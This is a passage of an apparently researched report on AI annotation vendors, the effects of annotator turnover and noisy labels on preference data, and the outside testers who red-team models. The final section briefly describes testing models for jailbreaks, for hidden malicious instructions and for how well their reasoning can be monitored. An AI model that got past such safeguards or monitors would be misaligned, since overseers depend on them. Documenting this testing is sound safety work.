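Some Kenyans have since tried to get work from Scale again under other identities. Scale runs another platform, Outlier, which checks workers' identities before giving them tasks. A reporter for the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch joined a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", whose organiser had a Kenyan phone number and offered verified Outlier accounts registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Nothing indicated that Remotasks was involved in the group. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*,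 the reporter pretended to be a Spaniard, and a man with a Kenyan number soon asked him to open an account in Spain on his behalf.

If that man had succeeded, Outlier's records would have shown a worker in Spain. A lab that ordered judgements from Spaniards would have received some from Nairobi, and might not have noticed anything wrong. The judgements might have been good, but the lab couldn't have known whose preferences it was training on, and the vendor's assurance about the worker's qualifications would have applied to someone else. AlgorithmWatch found offers to buy and sell accounts, but these don't establish how many people work this way.

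Workers with genuine accounts have also complained about Outlier. One worker told AlgorithmWatch that the platform had paid them nothing. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Outlier replied when AlgorithmWatch asked about accusations of wage theft, but did not answer its specific questions.

### How a project ends

Google gave Appen 59 days' notice in 2024, but the people who rate Google's AI have sometimes had much less. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on products such as the Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews (the summaries that appear with Google's search results) lost their jobs. They were laid off in at least two rounds, with little or no warning, according to a Wired investigation reported in Eastern Mirror's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors* (2025).

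The roughly 200 Google AI contractors who were laid off worked for GlobalLogic and other staffing companies. HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025) reported that they edited, rewrote and tested chatbots' answers, and that many had advanced degrees. If all of them belonged to GlobalLogic's group of about 1,800, the layoffs removed roughly one in nine. Andrew Lauzon, who joined in March 2024, had well over a year's experience when he was dismissed.

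Workers alleged that the layoffs were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. In February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union had already complained to the US labour board that GlobalLogic had illegally restricted staff from discussing their pay and fired a worker for starting such conversations. The timing makes retaliation plausible, but an ordinary reduction in Google's orders would look the same from outside.

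Longer notice is possible even for contractors. In 2024, Google Help contractors employed by the consulting firm Accenture negotiated a union contract that guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay.

Mercor's largest known project stop came on 11 November 2025. The company told contractors on Musen, its Instagram tagging project for Meta, that the project was ending because of "project scope changes", according to Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Musen had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, according to Futurism. Mercor restarted the work as Nova and cut pay from $21 to $16 an hour. A change of scope might explain why one project closed and another opened, but it is harder to see why it would lower the pay for the same work.

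Mercor can also cut the pay for each task without changing the hourly rate, by shortening the time allowed. Dzieza's investigation, available in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a retail specialist who had to invent requests that a model couldn't handle. Her time limit for each one fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. At $50 an hour, for example, her pay per task would drop from $400 to $175. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that requirements grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up and replaced them with new recruits.

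Projects start as abruptly as they stop. Mercor offered Katya a new project on a Sunday evening, a few days after she lost her first, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed. Mimi, a screenwriter, heard for five weeks that her paused project was about to resume. When it did, the tasks were harder and the time limits shorter. People waiting for a project to resume have to either keep their days free for work that may not come or take another job and be unavailable if it does.

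### Two studies of working conditions

Journalists mostly hear from people who want to talk to them, so their reporting may not reflect the whole workforce. However, the best two studies that took a more systematic approach, the American union's survey and Fairwork's assessment of Sama, found the same problems, although neither has a representative sample.

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, ran its survey with TechEquity between April and July 2025. They tested the questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. They received 160 responses and interviewed 15 respondents for about an hour each. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

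Workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three more hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Nearly a third had been through a suspension, usually without pay. More than half of those with a target time for each task thought it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Respondents were probably unhappier than average. Union networks reach people who are already interested in complaining, and TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* stated at the start that one of its aims was to help build "worker power". The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) used the results to call on data workers to organise. The answers may still be true, but the percentages describe 160 volunteers and don't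 represent the whole American workforce. They are also more informative about general raters than about the lawyers and doctors at Mercor.

The report's headline figure is that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for which they haven't had adequate training, but the detailed answers show that this includes everyone except the 13% who said it never happened. About 46% said it happened several times a week or more. That is still bad, and it is a better guide to how often labs receive judgements from people who don't feel ready to give them.

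Fairwork assessed Sama at the company's invitation in 2023, in the fieldwork that Muldoon and colleagues described, and returned for a second round that ended in October 2025. It studied documents, met managers and interviewed 32 current or recent workers in Kenya and Uganda, about 1% of the workforce. Sama refused access to its sites and permission for a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found interviewees through unions, researchers, worker organisations and a public call on social media. Fairwork says the sample isn't meant to be representative.

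Fairwork scored Sama 3 out of 10 in 2025, down from 5 in 2023, but conditions had not necessarily got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave Sama credit for promises, while in 2025 it counted only practices it could verify, and it couldn't confirm seven of Sama's 24 earlier commitments. A missing point means Fairwork lacked evidence, which doesn't prove a violation. Fairwork did confirm that Sama paid above the legal minimum wage and on time, and that Sama now matched the length of contracts to the length of projects.

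Sama's jobs were less secure than its advertising suggested. It gave annotators no permanent contracts, even if they had worked there for years. When a contract ended, workers went onto "the bench", where they waited without wages or benefits for a possible renewal, and Sama paid no severance if the renewal never came. Workers said fear of the bench made them work longer hours and stopped them from raising problems. Sama promised to keep complaints separate from renewal decisions, but Fairwork had not yet been able to check whether it did.

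### What a lab loses when people leave

A team comparing medical answers might be told to mark down any reply that leaves out an important warning. The written guidelines don't say whether a warning about ibuprofen and blood pressure is important for somebody who wants one tablet for a headache, so someone asks a supervisor. The supervisor decides that the warning matters only if the user plans to take the drug for several days, and everyone follows that rule from then on. The rule may be recorded only in an old Slack conversation. A new team could settle the question the other way, and both teams would have followed the guidelines correctly.

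Experienced people also work faster. Suppose new raters begin at half the speed of the old ones and catch up steadily over four weeks. A lab that replaced its whole team would lose a week's output, and one that replaced a quarter of it would lose less than two days'. Labs can usually tolerate a delay of that size. A change in how the team decides hard cases is more worrying, because the lab may not notice it.

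A vendor can waste this knowledge without dismissing anyone. One GlobalLogic worker told the union's interviewers that she had become good at judging a chatbot's answers for accuracy, tone and relevance. Then her tasks changed without warning, and she now does different work each day that makes little use of what she learned. A biologist with a doctorate said that she and other specialists were hired for their expertise but ended up doing the same work as everyone else.

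No vendor or lab has published a measured turnover rate for people who produce human feedback, or how long a replacement takes to match the judgements of the person who left. The closest figure is from the union's survey, whose respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year. That is compatible with high turnover but doesn't establish it. If the workforce stayed the same size and people left at a constant rate, a one-year median would mean that half left each year, but then only one in eight would have stayed for more than three years, and 21% of respondents had. Fast growth also shortens the median. Innodata had 3,459 more employees at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, so at least a third of its staff would have been new even if nobody had left.

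The evidence on training covers how soon people start work. Sama put new workers on training contracts of no more than ten days. Mercor gave Katya 45 minutes before her introductory call, and she worked that night until she had to sleep. A lab can't learn from either figure when a newcomer becomes as reliable as an experienced colleague. It could take days for labelling images, but it might take months for a rubric on a rare disease, and the lab would need another specialist to find out.

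Labs also depend on workers' goodwill, which is even harder to measure. Workers are often the first to notice that an instruction makes no sense. An AI fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the same instructions in quick succession and guessed that bad instructions caused three quarters of all poor work, though that guess may be far off. Workers who fear losing their place on a project have good reason not to report such problems.

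They may also take shortcuts. The retail specialist whose time limit kept falling eventually turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request that they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Vendors forbid this because they are supposed to be selling human expertise. But Lauzon said managers at GlobalLogic told raters who didn't know an answer to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour on research. A lab that buys such work pays human rates for a model's output, and it probably can't tell which items are affected.

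### The case for flexible work

Vendors have a reasonable argument for hiring by the project. Labs' orders are so irregular that a vendor with permanently employed chemists would have to pay most of them to do nothing between batches. Freelance contracts let it hire hundreds of chemists for a month. They also let Mercor grow from a start-up into a company with 30,000 active contractors in about three years.

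The arrangement also suits many workers. UCLA Anderson Review describes a survey in which about 60% of respondents did the work alongside something else. The researchers looked for people active on more than one platform, so this sample wasn't representative either. A tax lawyer with a full-time job may be disappointed when a project vanishes, but she can still pay her rent. Even respondents to the union's survey valued working from home at hours they chose. About a third of them had a disability, and some said they couldn't manage an ordinary job.

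But the same survey found that 45% had no other job. Flexible hours are worth less to someone who has to sit at a computer in case tasks appear. Workers would lose little of what they like about these jobs if vendors gave them a week's notice before stopping a project or paid them for waiting. Vendors benefit most from the flexibility to stop paying at once, and they could give up some of it without telling anyone when to work.

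Vendors can also grow quickly with full-time employees. Innodata increased its workforce by 52% in 2025, and 99% of its employees at the end of the year were full-time. It could do this partly because it had sites in countries with low wages. But full-time employees still cost money when a customer leaves, a risk that Mercor avoids. A vendor that hired American doctors full-time would need much steadier orders than labs have usually been willing to give.

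The supply of freelance experts also depends on how easily they can find other work. Dzieza reports that, apart from the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, hiring in the United States is at its lowest level for decades. In August 2025 the job site Handshake had over 16% fewer vacancies than a year before, and each vacancy drew 26% more applications. Total applications therefore rose by only about 6%, so the extra competition came mostly from the lack of jobs. Vendors can restaff a cancelled project within days partly because so many qualified people lack better work. If hiring recovers, the experts with the most options will probably be the first to stop answering messages outside normal working hours.

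## What does a change of vendor or workforce do to preference data?

A vendor that restaffs a cancelled project within days can deliver the next batch of comparisons on time and in the right format, but training on that batch may still change the model's behaviour in a different way. The lab may get fewer judgements. The new workers may make more mistakes, or they may work carefully but prefer different answers. Buying more data makes up for a shortage and, at extra cost, for mistakes, but it can't restore the preferences of the workers who left.

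A shortage is the easiest of these problems to quantify. Random error in an estimated preference shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so losing half the judgements makes the error about 41% larger. The lab can often wait, pay more, or reuse old comparisons for a while. Mistakes and changed preferences are harder to deal with, partly because the lab may not know they are in its data.

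### Random mistakes

Suppose careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(Δr), where Δr is the reward for A minus the reward for B. Suppose also that a fraction ε of judgements is reversed at random because annotators are tired, rushed or new. The lab then receives a vote for A if the annotator preferred A and recorded it correctly, or preferred B and recorded A by mistake.

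P(vote for A) = (1 − ε)σ(Δr) + ε(1 − σ(Δr)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δr)

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, about 73% of people prefer A. If 10% of judgements flip, the measured share falls to 68%, and if 20% flip, it falls to 64%. A reward model that fitted those figures exactly would estimate the gap as 0.78 or 0.57. Larger gaps shrink more. At 10% flips, a gap of 3 is estimated as 1.8, because A can't get more than 90% of the votes however bad B is. But A still gets most of the votes as long as fewer than half the judgements flip.

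Close pairs need the most comparisons. When people are almost evenly split, flipping a fraction ε of the votes multiplies A's lead by 1 − 2ε, while the random error stays about the same. To restore the original precision, the lab needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. The last column below gives the number of votes that would put a 55% preference two standard errors above an even split.

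| Judgements flipped | Comparisons needed, relative to none flipped | Votes needed to detect a 55% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 400 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 625 |
| 20% | 2.8 | about 1,100 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 2,500 |
| 40% | 25 | 10,000 |

No lab collects 400 votes on one pair, but the ratios still apply because a reward model pools evidence from many similar pairs. If the old team flipped 10% of judgements and the new one flips 20%, the lab needs about 78% more comparisons to estimate preferences as precisely as before.

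### When the new annotators prefer something else

Go back to the ibuprofen question, where only answer A includes the warning. Suppose 70% of the old annotators favour A but only 40% of the new ones do. If the new group supplies a share m of the votes, A gets

0.7(1 − m) + 0.4m = 0.7 − 0.3m

If the two groups supply equal numbers of votes, A gets 55% and still wins. Once the new group supplies more than two thirds of the votes, the majority switches to B and training starts to discourage the warning.

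Collecting more votes doesn't correct for the change in annotators. When the new group supplies three quarters of the votes, A's true share is 47.5%. With 100 votes, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the lab can't tell which answer is ahead. With 10,000 votes, it is half a point, and the lab can be almost certain that B is ahead. The lab has then measured its current annotators' preferences very accurately, but these differ from the preferences it was measuring before.

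A lab that looks only at vote shares can confuse a difference in preferences with careless annotation. Suppose the old group chooses A 70% of the time and the new group 40%. An even mix of the two gives A 55%, but so would the old group alone if it flipped 37.5% of its judgements at random. Asking the same people again would help to tell the two problems apart, since careless annotators contradict themselves more often than people who hold a different view. A reversed majority also suggests that the new team has different preferences or has understood the instructions differently, because random flips can't move a majority to the other side.

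The new preferences may be better. If pharmacists replace lay annotators, the lab probably wants the change and may have switched vendors to get it. The change is harmful when the lab doesn't know that the standard has changed, or has no reason to trust the new standard more than the old one.

### How often do annotators agree?

Inter-annotator agreement, or how often different people judge the same item the same way, has never been very high in preference labelling. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers asked Scale AI's labellers to pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with the labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would give 25%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers choosing between two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time.

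The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group. OpenAI hired about 40 people for the main work through Scale and the freelance site Upwork. These figures come from much weaker models than today's, and nobody has published equivalents for a current frontier lab.

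NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues reported annotator agreement of 0.89 for their 2025 dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But they calculated it after filtering out the worst disagreements, so we can infer little from it about how often the annotators originally disagreed.

What error rate does 72.6% agreement imply? If each pair has one right answer and each annotator flips it with probability ε, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

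agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for 72.6% gives an ε of about 16%, and a team with that error rate would need 2.2 times as many comparisons as one that made no errors. But the agreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and people were split 84 to 16 on every pair. A lab therefore can't tell from a vendor's agreement rate whether the annotators are careless or have different preferences.

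Repeated judgements are more informative. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. By the formula above, that corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 20%, but the conversion is inexact because participants could also answer "about the same". The sample is tiny and the task was unusual (judging how well a chatbot used its memories of a user). Still, these people agreed with themselves no more often than OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another, so much of the disagreement between annotators may come from people changing their minds.

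In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On 200 occasions, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as specific and accurate. This may be a failure of memory more than a lack of any preference, since the participants had read two unfamiliar texts only once. But it is a problem for vendors that ask annotators to write a sentence of justification as a quality check, because people can evidently write a fluent justification for an answer they rejected.

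*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of annotators' answers reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that the wording of the task can sway, and some reflect no preference at all. If that is right, a new team could label many pairs of responses differently without being worse or having different values, because the old team had no firm view on those pairs either.

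### What noisy labels do to a model

Researchers can't easily swap a lab's workforce, so they can instead reverse some of the labels in an existing dataset and train on the result. Wu did this with reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters, using HH-RLHF, a public collection of dialogue comparisons. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that would probably go unnoticed in a quality audit.

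The average gap between the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The noise formula puts the halfway point for close pairs at 25%, so these results are roughly as expected. Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels were wrong, this was no better than picking an answer at random. But the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the method was working.

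*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on answers more directly. A chatbot wrote 20 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked one, and GPT-5 judged whether that answer beat the chatbot's default answer. A win rate of 50% means the reward model's picks were no better than the default answers.

| Chatbot and task | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, with noise correction |
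|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen 1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered performance by 2 to 8 percentage points. This is a real but limited loss, and a new team would have to be very bad to add that much error. The original labels already contained mistakes, so the first column isn't a clean baseline. The models were also small, and a frontier lab might see more or less damage.

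The most worrying result is that Wu nearly destroyed the reward signal by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps, whereas reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Reversing close calls resembles a change of team more than random flipping does. Replacement annotators will rarely prefer gibberish to a good answer, but they may consistently settle borderline cases the other way, as a new supervisor might with the unwritten rule about ibuprofen warnings. No real team would reverse every close call, so Wu's version is an extreme case.

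### Does it matter who the annotators are?

Changing the workforce changes the preference data in some studies, though where the raters live seems to matter less than one might expect. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The analysis also accounted for country, but all the significant effects the paper lists are for gender, age, politics or ethnicity.

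These differences carried over into models. Ali and colleagues trained seven chatbots separately on ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, and training on liberals' instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. These effects are modest, given that the researchers replaced one group entirely with another. A real change of vendor would usually alter the mix of annotators much less, unless nearly everyone in the new location differed from the old team in some relevant way. Annotators within each group also disagreed with one another a great deal.

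Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta found something similar on a larger scale in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chatbot answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular advice for someone coping with a loss. In every country, many people preferred each kind of answer. Two American teams could therefore differ more than an American team and a Brazilian one, depending on how each vendor recruits.

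Other studies have found little or no effect of background. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten annotators chose the better course of action in each of a set of everyday scenarios. Demographic groups favoured each type of behaviour at similar rates across about 23,000 judgements. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) also found no significant effect of location, language or experience on whether people preferred answers edited to make them safer. But it had only 57 participants, and those whose first language was South Asian were half as likely as native English speakers to prefer the safer answer. The study was probably too small to rule out a meaningful effect.

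These findings are compatible if background matters for only some questions. Gender may well affect how people judge a sexist joke, but it probably doesn't affect whether they notice a bug in a program. For expert work, training and professional habits may matter more than any of the characteristics in these studies, but none of the studies compared, say, British and American doctors.

The answers annotators choose between also limit how much a change of team can affect the data. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that their answers mostly expressed secular and individualistic values. For 60 to 80% of prompts, a set of four answers from one model contained none expressing traditional values, or none stressing economic and physical security. If both answers in a pair are secular, a devout annotator and an atheist may pick the same one because it is clearer. A lab could then replace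 its whole workforce and see almost no difference in the preference data, while learning very little about what either team wanted.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Some judgements come from AI tools instead of the annotator. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, 22 September) that vendors had removed contractors from OpenAI projects for using AI tools. Cox had obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on the projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said vendors had dismissed people for this. One of the contractors said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

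Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes experts it catches using them. The internal rules tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to look instead for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Those clues help with written feedback, but a click on answer A looks the same whether a person or a model chose it.

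When annotators copy a chatbot's choices, the formula for mixing two groups applies, with the chatbot as the second group. Suppose 40% of people's votes but 90% of chatbots' votes go to a polished answer over a plainer, more accurate one. The polished answer wins once chatbots supply more than a fifth of the votes. At 1%, they barely affect the result. Several annotators may also consult the same chatbot, and their mistakes then won't cancel out. If two out of three annotators consult ChatGPT, the majority vote will probably match ChatGPT's choice, and if OpenAI is the customer, it will have paid people for its own model's output.

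Nobody has published a measurement of how often vendors' workers use AI on tasks for AI labs, so the best figures come from academic research. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 research tasks they had completed. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one task, but it contributed to only 1% of tasks. More than half of the affected tasks involved ratings, multiple choices or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check.

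The 5% of workers who used ChatGPT most accounted for 64% of the assisted tasks, though by Sehgal and colleagues' figures even they used it on only about one task in 18. A few such people make little difference in a large crowd. But if 5% of specialists used ChatGPT as often, a team of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and that person's work could be a noticeable share of the dataset.

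AI use among survey participants seems to vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, but the gap is too large to blame on a few misjudgements. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had seen model-written answers.

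The rate of AI use in vendors' work is probably above Prolific's 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found AI use more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and a rubric that takes hours is both. Vendors' workers also face shrinking time limits, which led the retail specialist in the previous section to use Copilot and ChatGPT. But vendors monitor workers' computers and dismiss those they catch using AI, while researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted tasks on Prolific. The true rate could plausibly be 2% or 20%.

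Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for several companies and sometimes chose answers at random, or deliberately picked the worst one. One saboteur can do little harm to ordinary preference data. If 1% of votes were deliberately wrong, the lab would need only about 4% more comparisons to make up for it. A saboteur who wrote rubrics could do more damage, because a model may apply each rubric to thousands of answers.

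### No published before-and-after test

No lab appears to have published a comparison of its preference data, or of the models trained on it, from before and after it changed vendors. The claim that the disruptions at Scale, Mercor, Appen or Sama made any model worse is therefore a reasonable inference from experiments like those above, but outsiders can't say how large the effect was, or even whether it was negative. According to Metz, OpenAI was moving towards suppliers such as Mercor for expertise it couldn't get from Scale, so its data may well have improved.

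Some of the evidence closest to a real test of changing the workforce comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. A separate set of labellers who had not taken the screening test also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, by margins similar to those among the training labellers. These results are encouraging for labs, but all the labellers came from the same vendors. Those who did the training work also shared instructions and a chat room where OpenAI answered their questions, so the tests left out much of what changes with a new supplier.

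NVIDIA's dataset allows an unplanned comparison of two vendors, Scale and Translated. Scale's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often judged the two about equal or only slightly different. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements. But Translated handled the non-English questions, which may have been easier and so produced answers of more equal quality, and the data can't separate the two explanations. If the vendors' habits caused the difference, a lab that switched from Scale to Translated would get ratings that made its models' answers look closer in quality, even if the answers hadn't changed.

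In the third, less reassuring result, Wu's 50 participants judged pairs from HH-RLHF and agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers, the best available comparison, had agreed with the original annotators only 63% of the time. Wu's participants were strangers doing a single short task without the training a vendor would have given them, but they fairly represent what a lab might get if it replaced its annotators in a hurry.

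At least in 2022, a large preference dataset could depend on a small group of annotators. Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators for the 169,352 comparisons in the original HH-RLHF labels, an average of almost 1,500 each, with one annotator per prompt.

### Can filtering, review and robust training absorb the damage?

One way AI labs deal with labellers' mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority answer. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, a vote of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. That is close to the 78% expected if labellers' errors were independent.

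Majority voting can magnify a change in annotators' preferences. If 70% of the old annotators favour answer A, a majority vote of five picks A about 84% of the time. If 40% of the new annotators favour it, the vote picks A about 32% of the time. A difference of 30 percentage points between the two groups becomes a difference of 52 points in the labels.

The evidence on filtering is mixed. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find labels that were probably wrong and reversed them, which changed about a quarter of one dataset and a fifth of another. Training chatbots on the corrected labels raised their win rate against a baseline from 51.0% to 55.7% in one case and from 59.4% to 60.2% in the other. But in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help.

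Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Using only the items on which all raters agreed worked worst, but that comparison is a bit unfair because raters disagreed on about 85% of items, leaving only about 260 for training. Averaging the ratings, which still gives one label per item, did almost as well as keeping them all. The disagreement probably contained useful information, so a lab that filters it out to get tidy data may lose more than it gains.

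Robust training has the most impressive results. The corrected method of Wang, Liu and colleagues assumes that some fraction of labels is wrong and largely ignores votes that contradict what the reward model has already learned. If the lab sets that fraction at 20%, a vote for B when A leads by 3 pushes the model with a strength of 0.12, compared with 0.95 in ordinary training. They also applied the correction to a method that trains the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a reward model. With 40% of the labels flipped, a Llama chatbot trained this way won 85.6% of dialogue comparisons, about the same as an ordinary one trained on the original labels (85.4%).

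So the reply is mostly right about random mistakes. It fails when preferences change, because the mathematics requires fewer than half the labels on any pair to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance of a flip vary from one item to another, which is more realistic, but its method still has to treat some disagreement as error. Suppose the new annotators have pushed support for the ibuprofen warning down to 47.5%. If the lab corrects for a 20% error rate, the figure falls to 45.8%, even further from the old team's 70%. Correcting for noise that wasn't there has made the new majority look larger.

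In OpenAI's Stagecraft project, Handshake recruits specialists to write realistic work tasks and reviews each submission twice before OpenAI reviews it a third time, according to a newsletter item, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). If each review independently caught half the bad submissions, one in eight would get through. But reviewers at one vendor work from the same instructions and will tend to miss the same things. If OpenAI replaced Handshake, two of the three reviews would change along with the workforce, and only OpenAI's reviewers could compare the new submissions with the old.

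## How exposed are red-teaming and safety evaluations?

A bad batch of preference data makes a model somewhat worse, but a bad safety test can leave the lab believing that a dangerous model is safe, and nobody may notice the error until someone misuses the model. Safety tests also need far fewer people than preference labelling, so losing a few testers can matter more.

Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models to describe their testing. The cards contain much more detail about the tests than about the people who did the testing.

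### The people involved

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four unnamed private red-teaming organisations that looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) before the model's release in September. They combined human expertise with automated tools, and OpenAI had worked with them for several releases.

People also label harmful material to train filters to recognise it, as Sama's workers once did for OpenAI. Labs now disclose very little about this work. OpenAI says that biology and cybersecurity experts and its own employees checked the test examples for the filter used to detect misuse of Astra, but it does not identify the experts or anyone who labelled training data.

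Specialists write tests of dangerous knowledge and take them too, because a model's score means little without an expert's score to compare it with. OpenAI used four such tests to judge whether Astra could help a beginner make a known biological weapon:

| Subject of the test | Questions | Who wrote them | Experts who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 322 | PhD-level virologists, for the non-profit SecureBio | 36 |
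| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 19 |
| Knowledge gained from hands-on experience | 60 | OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific | No number given |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | Scientists with relevant PhDs | 12 |

Volunteers take part in uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two such trials, both in biology.

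Labs' own staff and government institutes also do some of this work. OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra while it searched for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. Anthropic red-teamed Claude Opus 4.6 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the British institute's American counterpart.

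### Named and unnamed testers

OpenAI names some of its outside testers. SecureBio assessed Astra's knowledge of biology, the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability, and another company, Gray Swan, measured how well Astra resisted malicious instructions hidden in websites and files. Anthropic names METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It had earlier used the consulting firm Deloitte for expert red-teaming in biology, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of labs' disclosures, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also lists a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find.

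Google discloses less. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind mentions "subject matter experts" who helped estimate the cost of cyberattacks, but doesn't identify them in that passage. The newsletter thezvi complained that Google also hadn't named the institutions that tested Gemini 3, so readers couldn't check with them. All the internal safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card come from automated tests.

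None of the outside testers named here is one of the nine annotation vendors, so the failure of a company like Mercor might leave the most important tests of dangerous abilities unaffected. But Mercor advertises red-teaming jobs, so somebody is presumably buying that work. The labs' secrecy makes it hard to confirm, but most likely annotation vendors supply routine probing and labelling, while specialist organisations run the tests that determine whether a lab treats a model as dangerous.

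Several competing labs rely on the same specialist, SecureBio. It supplied one of OpenAI's four tests, assessed Astra's abilities separately and then tested its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison shows that Anthropic and at least one other developer used SecureBio's virology questions in their tests. If SecureBio closed, these labs would all lose its expertise at once.

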